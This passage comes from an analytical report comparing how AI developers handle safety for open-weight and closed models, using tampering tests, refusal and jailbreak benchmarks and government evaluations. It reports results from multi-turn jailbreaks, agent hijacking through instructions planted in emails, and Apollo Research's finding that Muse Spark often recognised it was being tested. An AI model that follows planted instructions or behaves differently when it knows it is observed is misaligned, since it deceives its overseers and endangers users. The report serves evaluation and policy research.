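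The cuts may also be easier to undo than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, which applied from the start of training. K3.1 Pro is an extended version of K3, so it keeps whatever K3 had learned about hacking. Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how much more training it would take to recover the missing 9.5 points. Public code and vulnerability reports would provide plenty of training data.

The timing makes some of Moonshot's motives hard to judge. A week before the announcement, the Chinese government proposed export controls on AI technology for generating malware and restrictions on tools for discovering vulnerabilities. In July the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Both gave the company a reason to want to look responsible. But the Chinese proposal probably came too late to explain the decision to filter the data, because Moonshot must have done that before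 it finished training the model.

Moonshot makes a similar argument to Z.ai's for open weights, saying that they let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Removing the cyber data is slightly at odds with this argument, since the 90.5% version would also have been more useful to a hospital searching its old software for flaws.

Moonshot offers companies that host its models the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which compares their copies' performance with that of its own service. Moonshot made it to catch hosts that run Kimi badly, such as those whose copies make mistakes when calling other software. A similar tool could check whether a host's filters catch harmful requests. Hosts wouldn't have to install filters, but customers would know which ones had.

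### Who has moved testing before release?

Z.ai let outsiders test GLM-5.3 before it made the weights public, two months after telling the Future of Life Institute that it commissioned no such testing. So far it has done this for only one flagship model. Z.ai has said nothing about the results, so it is impossible to tell whether the testing was thorough.

Moonshot has also shifted safety work to before release, but mainly into the training data. It did compare the two versions of K3.1 Pro in a pre-release test, though only on cybersecurity.

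Mistral published Large 4's weights 23 days after it started selling the model. That was long enough for a round of testing like Z.ai's, but Mistral has given no sign that it used the time that way. DeepSeek shows no sign of a change either. Its most detailed safety report is still the one on R1. It released V4.1-Flash, the strongest open-weight model on Moonshot's hacking test, without announcing any cuts to the model's cyber training and with no known period of vetted access.

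## What do developers do for safety when they release some models and keep the best closed?

OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta publish the weights of some models and keep stronger ones on their own servers. Comparing an open and a closed model from the same company removes most differences in wealth, country and management. The same staff often handle safety for both. At Meta, for instance, a preparedness team rated both the closed Muse Spark and the open-weight Muse Glimmer for severe risks.

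The main remaining difference is capability. On a general index of ability, Muse Glimmer scores 35 and the closed Muse Spark 1.2 scores 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026). A weaker model can reasonably get a shorter safety report. The models also differ in purpose. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that Meta compressed Muse Glimmer to run on a personal computer.

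### OpenAI's two releases in one week

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5 two days later, and judged both under the same safety framework, so changing standards can't explain a difference in their safeguards. As a precaution, it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and protected it with filters, monitoring and account bans. Gpt-oss stayed below High even after the worst-case retraining, and OpenAI left filters and monitoring to whoever runs the model.

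The nonprofits METR and SecureBio worked on both gpt-oss and GPT-5.5. But OpenAI ran the expensive retraining test on gpt-oss because it was about to publish that model's weights, and it later skipped such a test for GPT-5.5 because it was keeping those weights private. This is good evidence that a developer can adapt its safety work to the release method.

OpenAI's closed models also saved it some of the work on gpt-oss. It reused data filters from GPT-4o, and it already had o3 as a benchmark for how much risk it would accept. A start-up with no closed models would have had to create its own filters and benchmark or do without them.

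The care OpenAI took with gpt-oss may not be typical, though. It was the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019, and it attracted a lot of attention. OpenAI might take less care if it released such models regularly.

### Google and Alibaba

Google regularly releases open-weight models called Gemma alongside its closed Gemini models. It publishes much more about severe risks from Gemini than from Gemma. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out how the company identifies capability levels at which a frontier model could pose severe risk without further safeguards. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* applies the framework to one model. Its cybersecurity section, for example, considers how far Gemini 3 Pro could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks.

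For Gemma 3, Casper and colleagues found one to three sentences on choosing training data for safety and no mention of a tampering test. When Google announced the model in March 2025, it said that thorough tests of its more capable models often inform its assessment of less capable ones. But it tested Gemma 3 specifically for help with making harmful substances, because the model was better at science, and reported a low level of risk.

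Google DeepMind has since made a broader claim on its Gemma 4 page, where it promises these models the "same rigorous" treatment, presumably the same as Gemini's. That treatment might not include a tampering test, which is necessary for Gemma but not for Gemini.

Alibaba has published little about safety work on either its closed or its open-weight models. The Future of Life Institute found no dangerous-capability assessment for Alibaba's closed flagship, Qwen 3.5 Max, and Casper and colleagues found only a few sentences on safe training data for the open-weight Qwen3. Meta has since published results from testing the small open-weight Qwen3.6-27B for dangerous chemistry and biology knowledge, which it did as a comparison for Muse Glimmer.

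Alibaba reports very little about the safety of both its open-weight models and its closed flagship, so the cause is probably something else about the company, or what Chinese regulators ask it to publish, rather than open release.

### Meta's course from Llama to Muse

Meta is the most informative case because its best model was open, then closed, and the company has since resumed releasing weights. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in a public letter that open source AI would be safer than the alternatives. He wrote that outsiders could scrutinise open models and that large institutions could use their greater computing power to restrain small groups of attackers. He also said Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so giving Llama away didn't undercut its revenue.

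Meta published its first safety framework in February 2025 and released Llama 4 in April. The model card described tests of whether the model could help with chemical and biological weapons and with cyberattacks, but gave no scores. Meta also supplied guard models and advised developers to put safeguards around Llama. In July, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

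Meta kept its next flagship model, Muse Spark, closed. It published a new version of its safety framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 7 April 2026. It launched the model the next day, according to *Muse Spark* (2026), an assessment by AIAL, a research group in Dublin. The new framework makes a high risk rating more likely, because a model now qualifies if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe; previously, it had to "uniquely enable" one. But the framework also loosens the response to a high rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", provided that Meta has shown that the safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

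The new rule applied to Muse Spark immediately. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rates the model as high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Meta added a system that refuses dangerous requests, tools that detect persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of users' behaviour. It then judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower.

The report came out 20 days after the launch and runs to about 156 pages. It covers deception, privacy and flattery as well as weapons, and it includes some unflattering results. For example, Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had seen. Meta investigated and found that this affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities.

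Two more reports on closed models followed in June and July. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version that reasons for longer and assigns it the same risk levels as Muse Spark. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) again gives a high risk rating before safeguards and a moderate one after.

On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, its first open-weight model since Llama 4. In another essay published that day, Zuckerberg argued that the United States and its allies should lead in open source AI, and that American developers are hurt by restrictions on training data that foreign developers don't face, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. Meta was already planning an open version of Muse Spark, and CNA reported its release in October.

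### What Meta published about Muse Glimmer

The safety section of Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, a model card on Hugging Face, is a few screens long and refers readers to a separate report for more detail on the evaluations. The table below compares Meta's two models with OpenAI's pair from August 2025.

| | Muse Spark (closed) | Muse Glimmer (open) | GPT-5 (closed) | gpt-oss (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
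| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, loss of control | Chemistry and biology; other ratings inferred | Chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Same areas as GPT-5 |
| Outside testers | Apollo Research and others | None mentioned in the model card | METR, SecureBio and others | SecureBio, with METR among the reviewers |
| Tampering test | Left out because users lack the weights | None mentioned in the model card | None for the later GPT-5.5 | Two kinds of retraining |
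| Deployment-side safeguards | Refusal system, misuse detection, monitoring | Advice to add guardrails | Filters, monitoring, account bans | Left to whoever runs the model |
| Main safety documents | Report of about 156 pages | Section of a model card, with a linked report | System card | Model card and a research paper |

Muse Glimmer falls outside Meta's definition of frontier AI because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta's framework commits it to a preparedness report for every frontier release, open or closed, so it didn't have to produce one for Muse Glimmer. The preparedness team assessed the model anyway, "as a matter of prudence". The team tested Muse Glimmer's knowledge of chemistry and biology and its grasp of the practical obstacles that real attackers face. They rated the risk moderate or lower, partly because larger open-weight models such as Kimi K3 have more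 of this knowledge.

Meta also trained some protections into the weights. Besides the usual refusal training, it taught Muse Glimmer to ask before taking irreversible actions, resist instructions hidden in web pages or files, and share as little personal data as possible. These protections suit a model that runs on someone's laptop with access to their files. Meta published two test results in this area even though the similar-sized Gemma 4 did better on both. In one, hidden instructions succeeded in 28.4% of attacks on Muse Glimmer and 25.6% of attacks on Gemma.

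The card gives less detail about filters. Meta says it tested the model with safeguards that screen requests and answers, but the card doesn't name them, so developers can't reproduce the tested combination from its description.

The lack of any mention of a tampering test is more serious, because Muse Glimmer is easy to retrain. On launch day, Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) explained how to retrain it and listed a single H100 processor as the minimum hardware for a light version. That ease would also make a tampering test easier for Meta to run. The model has 30 billion weights, about a tenth of the size that FAR.AI's free toolkit can handle on one machine, so the basic test should cost no more than the $41,000 estimated earlier.

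### Why did Meta's safety reporting grow?

Meta published a few paragraphs on severe risks for Llama 4 and about 156 pages for Muse Spark, when it also stopped releasing its flagship model's weights. This could suggest that closing a model leads a developer to report more. One possible reason is that the wider community can inspect and assess open models independently, as Meta notes in its framework, whereas readers of a report on a closed model depend much more on what the company tells them.

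But Meta also began reporting more about its open-weight models. Muse Glimmer's card gives six chemistry and biology scores, compares them with those of three other companies' models, and rates the risk in each of three areas. Llama 4's card gave no scores for these dangers, even though Llama 4 was Meta's flagship and Muse Glimmer is a small secondary model. Meta's decision to close its flagship can't directly explain the better reporting on an open model.

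Rising capability explains more of Meta's disclosure. Muse Spark was the first model for which Meta reported a high rating, and a company that wants to launch such a model has to show why its safeguards are good enough. Muse Glimmer also scores 35 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 14 for Llama 4 Maverick. But capability alone doesn't produce disclosure, since xAI is also close to the frontier and published far less about Grok 4.1.

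California's law on frontier models probably played a large part in Meta's new framework. The law took effect in January 2026, three months before the framework. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Meta uses the same figure in its new definition of frontier AI. The framework also adds protection for whistleblowers and summaries for the authorities of the risks from using models internally, both of which the law deals with. Meta says regulatory requirements may prompt further reports.

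European law has had a similar effect on summaries of training data, which the AI Act requires developers to publish for both open and closed models. AIAL grades these summaries. *Gemma 4* (AIAL, 2026) gives the summary for Google's open-weight model 89 for transparency, while the one for the closed Muse Spark gets 72. So an open-weight model can have the better summary when the same requirement applies to both, though these grades don't measure safety testing.

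The law can't account for all of Meta's reporting. California requires a summary of the risk assessment, but nobody required Meta to publish results on flattery or on Muse Spark's personality. A new lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, built the Muse models while competing with companies that already published long system cards. When Meta announced the framework, it presented its reports as a way to show what it tested and where the tests fell short. New managers and the example of rivals probably explain much of the extra length. Despite the longer reports, Meta's risk assessment grade in the Future of Life Institute's outside index rose only from D to D+.

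### Do open models inherit safety work or go without it?

Developers that release some models and keep their best closed can argue that the open-weight models benefit from safety work funded by the closed ones. But most of the safety effort may instead go to the closed models, with the open ones getting what is left. Some kinds of safety work transfer from closed to open models much better than others, so it helps to assess each kind separately.

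Developers can easily reuse a closed model's data filters, test questions and safety training methods on an open-weight model, along with their staff's expertise. Meta trained Muse Glimmer partly on Muse Spark's answers, which may also have passed on some of the larger model's tendency to refuse requests. Developers can't carry over monitoring or account bans. The closed model's risk rating carries over only if the weaker model is less dangerous under the conditions in which people will use it.

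Meta didn't report separate tests of Muse Glimmer for cyberattacks or loss of control. It inferred that the risk in both areas was moderate or lower because the stronger Muse Spark had received that rating. This seems reasonable and saves money, but Meta's tests of Muse Spark left out malicious retraining, on the explicit assumption that users wouldn't have the weights. That was a good reason to skip the test for a closed model, but it doesn't apply to Muse Glimmer, whose weights are open.

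The conclusion may still be right for cyberattacks. When OpenAI retrained gpt-oss on hacking puzzles, the model hardly improved, and Muse Glimmer may be too weak for retraining to make it dangerous. But the framework would have required more if Meta had classed Muse Glimmer as frontier AI. For open-weight releases, the framework calls for training the model in the dangerous subject to estimate how capable others could make it.

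Meta did test chemistry and biology directly, and its results can be used to compare both its own models and Google's. The first three tests cover practical laboratory problems in different fields. The two WMDP tests cover theoretical knowledge of potentially dangerous subjects, and ProtocolQA measures how well the model finds mistakes in laboratory instructions. The averages are unweighted means of the six scores.

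| Test | Muse Spark (closed) | Muse Glimmer (open) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | Gemma 4 31B (open) | Kimi K3 (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 54.4% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 50.6% | 58.9% |
| Human pathogens | 55.7% | 52.3% | 64.3% | 54.0% | 59.6% |
| Virology | 49.7% | 37.0% | 46.9% | 43.5% | 48.0% |
| WMDP biology | 88.4% | 86.5% | 90.1% | 85.9% | 89.1% |
| WMDP chemistry | 85.6% | 75.2% | 85.6% | 80.5% | 84.2% |
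| ProtocolQA | 87.3% | 80.2% | 89.9% | 75.8% | 81.9% |
| **Average** | **70.2%** | **62.1%** | **70.8%** | **65.1%** | **70.3%** |

Meta tested the closed models in April and published the open models' scores in August, so the test conditions may have differed somewhat. Refusals can also lower a score, which is why Meta left Claude out of this part of its April comparison.

Gemma 4 is only about six points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on average, a much smaller gap than their difference in size would suggest, and it is slightly ahead in molecular biology. Google's general argument that tests of stronger models inform its view of weaker ones is therefore less reassuring here. Gemini's filters may be part of what makes it safe enough to offer, and a downloaded copy of Gemma has almost as much knowledge without them. Google needs to show what Gemma 4 can do with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did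 for gpt-oss.

For OpenAI, the documents support the claim that open models inherit safety work from closed ones, because gpt-oss benefited from earlier work and got a demanding test of its own. Google makes the same claim for Gemma, but it is harder to check. Alibaba has published too little safety work on its closed flagship for anyone to say that its open models inherit much. The evidence in Meta's documents is mixed. Muse Glimmer inherited methods, staff and probably some good habits, but the closed models got the outside testing and the longest reports. Muse Glimmer is also less dangerous, so its shorter report doesn't by itself show neglect, but that doesn't justify leaving out a cheap tampering test.

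#### The harder case of Muse Spark Open

The open-weight version of Muse Spark is a better test of Meta's approach because it is much closer in ability to the closed models. Meta says in its framework that it would update a preparedness report for changes such as a move from closed to open release. It also promises to assume that attackers can retrain any model whose weights it publishes. If the open version kept the knowledge that led to Muse Spark's high rating, Meta would have to show that its safeguards survive such retraining, which no published method has achieved against a determined attacker.

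Meta could argue that the release adds little risk because Kimi K3 was already available and matches Muse Spark's average on these six tests. Even in April, one unnamed open-weight model roughly matched Muse Spark on Meta's tests of the obstacles facing real attackers. This argument about marginal risk is reasonable, but it differs somewhat from the one in the framework. Meta chooses which catastrophes to guard against by asking what people could not do without general-purpose AI, so a rival's release doesn't remove any of them from consideration.

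The framework's sample standard for biology also shows how much its rules depend on a closed service. The standard requires safe responses to at least 80% of dangerous requests, and to at least 40% when attackers use known tricks. Muse Spark scored 98% on the first measure on Meta's own service. But a good refusal score before release is little evidence of how a copy will behave once an attacker has removed its refusals. The extra round of safety training that Mint reported for Muse Spark Open should help ordinary users, but it would meet the framework's standard only if its effects also lasted through retraining.

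## What does the behaviour of Llama, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and Gemma models show about their makers' effort?

Anyone with enough hardware can test how a released model behaves, so safety scores for open-weight models are much easier to find than figures on what their developers spend on safety. But the scores depend heavily on the test, and the same model can look strict in one and compliant in another.

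### What the benchmarks measure

A refusal benchmark is a list of requests that a model should refuse. Testers send the requests, and a second model usually judges whether the answers were harmful. A jailbreak benchmark disguises such requests or adds pressure to comply, to test whether the model still refuses. Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful answer. Some benchmarks also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

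The Future of Life Institute collected scores from several public benchmarks in May 2026 for its summer index. Stanford University's HELM Safety averages five tests, covering jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests, hostile probing, social bias and harmless requests that sound dangerous. AIR-Bench contains 5,694 requests that break laws or company policies, in 314 risk categories, and a model's score is the share it properly refuses. The Center for AI Safety averages six tests, including attacks on AI agents, pressure to lie, and expert questions about virology that could help someone cause harm. Lower scores are better on these six tests.

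| Model | Weights public | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | Center for AI Safety average (lower is better) | Hazardous virology questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-max-preview | No | 0.98 | 0.86 | 56.3 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 0.97 | 0.93 | 42.3 | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 0.96 | 0.86 | 34.8 | 42.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 0.87 | 0.77 | 57.7 | 99.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | No | 0.87 | 0.77 | 47.1 | 43.9% |
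| GLM 5.1 | Yes | 0.81 | 0.94 | 54.5 | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 0.80 | 0.78 | 60.2 | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.40 | 69.3 | 100% |

(The index calls the virology figure a refusal rate but treats lower as better, so it must be the share of questions that the model did not refuse.)

The three open-weight models average 0.76 on HELM Safety, compared with 0.93 for the five closed ones. They also do worse on the Center for AI Safety's tests, where lower scores are better, averaging 61 against 48. On AIR-Bench, however, the open-weight GLM 5.1 has the highest score of all, and the open-weight group trails only because of Mistral. The other two average 0.86, slightly above the closed group. TrustLLM, a fourth benchmark in the index, hardly separates the models, since all eight score between 0.50 and 0.62.

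Some of the differences come from how the index calculates its averages. Gemini scored 0.00 on HELM's test of social bias, where guessing among the three possible answers would score about 0.33. Gemini most likely answered in the wrong format, which the exact-match scoring counted as wrong. The index left this zero out of Gemini's average but kept Mistral's score of 0.14, which is also worse than guessing. Dropping the bias test for every model raises DeepSeek to about 0.89, just above Gemini, and Mistral to about 0.81, overtaking GLM 5.1, which drops to 0.77.

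Gemini's AIR-Bench average also looks wrong, because it is lower than all four of the area scores it combines. Qwen's average on the Center for AI Safety's tests probably makes Qwen look better than it should, because it leaves out the attacks on agents, on which DeepSeek, GLM and Mistral all scored above 75. Differences of a few points in the table therefore mean very little. Mistral's low AIR-Bench score is much harder to dismiss, because the model did badly in all four areas.

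In the virology column, closed models did not consistently refuse more questions than open-weight ones. Gemini and Qwen, both closed, answered almost every question, as the open-weight models did. Grok refused more than half, nearly as many as Claude, although Grok's maker received a failing overall grade in the index.

### Attacks that continue over a conversation

The index has no scores for any Llama or Gemma model. The most useful comparison for those is an older one by the network company Cisco. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) sent 1,024 hostile prompts to each of eight open-weight models, then ran automated attacks that continued over several messages and could adapt to the model's answers. A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

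| Model | Attacks that succeeded in one message | Attacks that succeeded over several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

The average attack success rate rose from 13% to 64% when the attacker could continue the conversation. Chang and colleagues inferred that the differences between models came from the developers' priorities. They argued that Meta and Alibaba concentrated on capability and left further safety measures to whoever builds on the model, while Google and OpenAI put more into safety. They based this partly on the companies' own documents, in which Meta describes developers as "in the driver seat" on safety, Mistral says that Large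 2 has no moderation mechanisms, and Google mentions "rigorous safety protocols".

Inferring effort from behaviour is plausible for Mistral and Meta, whose models behaved much as one would expect from the companies' documents. The inference is weak for Google because the Gemma model tested has only 1 billion weights, against 70 billion for the Llama model, and may be too limited to follow a long manipulation or give a useful harmful answer. Gemma did worse than Qwen against single-message attacks, where this limitation would matter less.

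Cisco's later tests of closed models give another reason to doubt that Google's priorities explain Gemma's resistance. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts per model and 6,986 longer attacks in total. The longer attacks succeeded 73.4% of the time against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. If the explanation were right, we'd expect Google's flagship to resist too. The two studies used different attacks, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but a difference this large makes the explanation less likely.

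Among the closed models, success rates for the longer attacks ranged from 7.9% to 88.3%, so keeping the weights private evidently doesn't guarantee resistance. Claude Opus 4.5 was near the bottom at 11.2%, and GPT-5.4 was at 24.7%. When Conley and Chang turned on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of longer attacks dropped by almost 45 percentage points. This is especially relevant to spending because the drop was larger than the gap between Llama and Phi-4 in the earlier study and came from a setting that a customer can change.

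Cisco has a commercial interest in both studies because it sells products that protect AI models from such attacks. The first study also used models that were already old, including Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 from 2024. Neither study covers Llama 4 or Gemma 4. The Gemma 4 result in Meta's model card, mentioned earlier, concerns hidden instructions rather than harmful requests from users.

Other tests rank the same families differently. *From ASR to ASP* (2025) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma resisted its attempts to make them ignore their instructions, while Mistral was among the models that scored between 80% and 100% for vulnerability. In another study, Llama looked nearly defenceless and Mistral again did badly.

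### The American government's tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents using R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those using the leading American models to be hijacked, or diverted from the user's task by instructions planted in material such as an email. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

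CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Its jailbreak result therefore applies to a downloaded copy, without the keyword list and second model that DeepSeek adds to its own service. If CAISI included gpt-oss in the jailbreak test, DeepSeek's result is still poor by comparison, and the comparison is fair because both models are open-weight.

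CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary announced the findings as evidence that "American AI dominates", so independent tests are useful. FAR.AI has since tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Security Stress Test* reports that the model blocked every harmful request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism when the testers asked directly, but that their three kinds of jailbreak succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The refusals of direct requests show that DeepSeek did some safety training, or copied the results of such training, but not that it tried to make the refusals hard to get around.

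CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro covers capability and cost but not safeguards. Its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking adds a test of political censorship but does not test whether the model will help with weapons or attacks. The joint assessment of the newer Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI was mainly about capability, and the model's hosting setup limited the tests the two centres could run.

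The most detailed safeguard results for a recent Chinese model are in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Again the testers downloaded the weights and ran them without extra filters. They found:

| Test | Design | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber requests | 30 requests with a clearly stated harmful purpose, alone and with the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most, with or without a jailbreak |
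| Developing exploits | 10 long tasks on known browser flaws, up to 300 messages each | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Scored for compliance and detail, but not accuracy | Answered more than the American models but less than other Chinese ones |
| Agent hijacking, known attacks | The best of 31 public attacks for each situation | Never hijacked |
| Agent hijacking, new attacks | Automated search for an attack that works | Held out longer than other open-weight models but less long than closed American ones |

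Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. An attacker who used a public jailbreak could therefore get a worse answer than one who phrased the request innocently.

Although the comparison with American models is a fair test of what customers get, it doesn't reliably show how well each developer trained its model. CAISI ran Claude and GPT-5.5 with their makers' filters on, so the filters may have blocked some requests that the models did not refuse. To compare the effort put into training the models, CAISI would have to turn those filters off for the safeguard tests, as it did for the capability tests.

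### How GLM can refuse 94% of requests and also refuse none

GLM 5.1 refused 94% of harmful requests on AIR-Bench, more than any other model in the index. But GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's cyber and biology tasks, according to a TechCrunch report cited by The Next Web. A reader might conclude from the first result alone that Z.ai takes refusals more seriously than Anthropic does, or from the second alone that it does no safety training.

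Most of the gap is unlikely to come from Z.ai loosening the model between the two versions tested, because each version shows the same contrast on its own. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with a stated malicious purpose but none of the exploit tasks. GLM 5.1 answered 98.4% of the hazardous virology questions.

The type of task explains more. The requests in AIR-Bench are meant to be clear violations, and a model can learn to recognise them from their wording. The exploit tasks in CAISI's test supply flawed software and require the model to write a working attack on it, which a legitimate security researcher might also want. Many questions about troubleshooting a virology experiment could likewise come from legitimate researchers. Neither kind of request states a bad intention, so a model that has learned to refuse stated bad intentions helps with both.

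GLM 5.1's other scores partly support this. On XSTest, the part of HELM Safety with harmless requests that sound dangerous, it scored only 0.46, apparently because it refused many of them. Every other model scored at least 0.75. But GLM 5.1 also had the lowest score of the eight models on plainly harmful requests, 0.81, so excessive caution doesn't fully explain its behaviour.

The expert tasks matter more than the 94% to someone planning an attack, because an attacker can leave out the malicious purpose and the most dangerous help is usually technical. SaferAI's result is therefore more worrying than AIR-Bench is reassuring, but it is imprecise. The Next Web doesn't report how many tasks there were, or whether SaferAI used Z.ai's service or its own copy of the model. CAISI's version of the same finding covers only 10 tasks. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still have about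 a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten, if each refusal were independent.

Safeguards also barely hindered UK AISI's cyber tests of other recent open-weight models, although DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused. The same model refused all of FAR.AI's direct requests.

### From behaviour to spending

A developer can get refusals cheaply, sometimes unintentionally, by training on another model's answers. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, though the company hadn't added them deliberately. Those answers would have included some of OpenAI's refusals. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the software company Graphistry raised the possibility that Z.ai had illegally trained GLM-5.2 on answers from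 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The researchers haven't proved it, and Z.ai didn't respond to Axios.

If Graphistry is right, some of GLM-5.2's good behaviour was copied from OpenAI and Anthropic models, so those companies paid for it. Copying could also help explain why GLM-5.2 refuses unevenly. A model trained on a closed model's answers can learn to refuse malicious requests, but it doesn't acquire the filters around the closed model, which may account for many of the refusals on exploit tasks. A developer can also discard the refusals it copies and keep the useful answers. Neither explanation can be tested from the model's scores alone.

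Political rules also affect how Chinese models behave. CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking about subjects on which the Chinese Communist Party has an official position. Its Chinese answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, and its English answers with 7%. Some of this agreement could come from its Chinese training text, but developers in China also have a legal reason to train their models on such subjects. That training costs money and may appear in a company's accounts as safety spending. It could raise scores on a broad benchmark such as AIR-Bench, which includes societal risks, without making a model less likely to help with a cyberattack.

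Leniency can also be deliberate. Z.ai presents its models as tools for defenders, who need help with exploits to test their own systems. A closed developer can refuse such requests from the public and give vetted customers a looser version, as Anthropic does. An open-weight developer releases the same weights to everyone, and an attacker can remove the refusals by further training. The developer could reasonably decide that refusing exploit work would mostly inconvenience honest users. That argument is weaker for hazardous virology, where far fewer people have a legitimate need for the answers. In either case, a developer should still test how much help its model can give.

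Scores from a company's hosted service may not apply to the model's downloadable weights. A filter around the service can raise a refusal score without changing the weights, and a different hosting company can produce a different result. CAISI warns that its findings for GLM-5.2, especially the safeguard results, might not hold for Z.ai's own service. The index's benchmark tables don't identify which copies of DeepSeek, GLM and Mistral produced the scores. Axios reported that Z.ai later delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 to strengthen its controls, so GLM-5.2 may be a poor guide to what the company does now.

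These problems make good scores less informative than bad ones. Suppose 90% of developers who invest seriously in safety would pass a simple refusal test, and 60% of those who don't would also pass, because refusals are easy to copy. If we start by assuming a developer is equally likely to be either kind, a pass raises the chance that it invests seriously from 50% to only 60%, while a failure lowers it to 20%. The numbers are invented, but the asymmetry will exist whenever developers can pass a test without much work.

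On that reasoning, the evidence of low effort is clearest for Mistral. Large 3 refused only 40% of the AIR-Bench requests and scored 0.47 on HELM's jailbreak test, the lowest in the index on both, and Large 2 came last in Cisco's study. Mistral could have improved refusals at little expense, so it either didn't consider them a priority or chose to leave them to its customers. It reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, which suggests that the company has since done more, at least in that area.

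Qwen's near-perfect HELM score is much weaker evidence of Alibaba's effort, because it belongs to a closed model. Against the open-weight Qwen3-32B, 86% of Cisco's longer attacks succeeded. The two results come from different tests and models about a year apart, so they don't prove that Alibaba protects its closed models better.

None of these scores measures how well a model resists retraining for misuse, the safeguard that would matter most after a release. CAISI left the refusals in place in every model it tested. An open-weight developer that spent heavily on filtering dangerous biology out of its training data could still get a poor refusal score, because its model would answer the questions, but badly. CAISI's biology test would also count those answers as failures, since it doesn't check whether they are correct.

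## Does the open-source community do the safety work that developers leave undone?

Governments, nonprofits, universities and the network company Cisco ran most of the tests in the previous section, and there is no sign that the models' developers paid for them. If outsiders do enough of this work, a developer that publishes its weights could spend less on safety without making anyone less safe. Outsiders do a lot of safety work, some of which would be impossible with closed models, but most of it can't replace the work a developer skips. Large companies also pay for much of what people call community work.

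### The argument for sharing the work

In his 2024 letter, Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer because outsiders could scrutinise them. According to Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models*, he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* in July 2026 that developers can help make models safer if the models are widely available. He thought it more dangerous for a few big technology companies, working closely with the government, to control powerful closed models. The article treated this as easy for Meta to say, since the company had closed its own best model. It also predicted that Meta was unlikely to open Muse Spark any time soon, but Meta released an open-weight version less than three months later.

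*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) makes a fuller argument, that safety depends on the whole system at least as much as on the model. A model can't detect whether a bank or a fraudster will send the polite message it writes about an overdue payment, but the company running the service may know. If the model is open-weight, that company controls every safety tool around it, and no supplier can change the model without warning. The paper came out of a November 2024 meeting in San Francisco, which Mozilla and Columbia University organised and paid for. More than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists attended, including staff from Meta, Mistral, Google DeepMind and Hugging Face.

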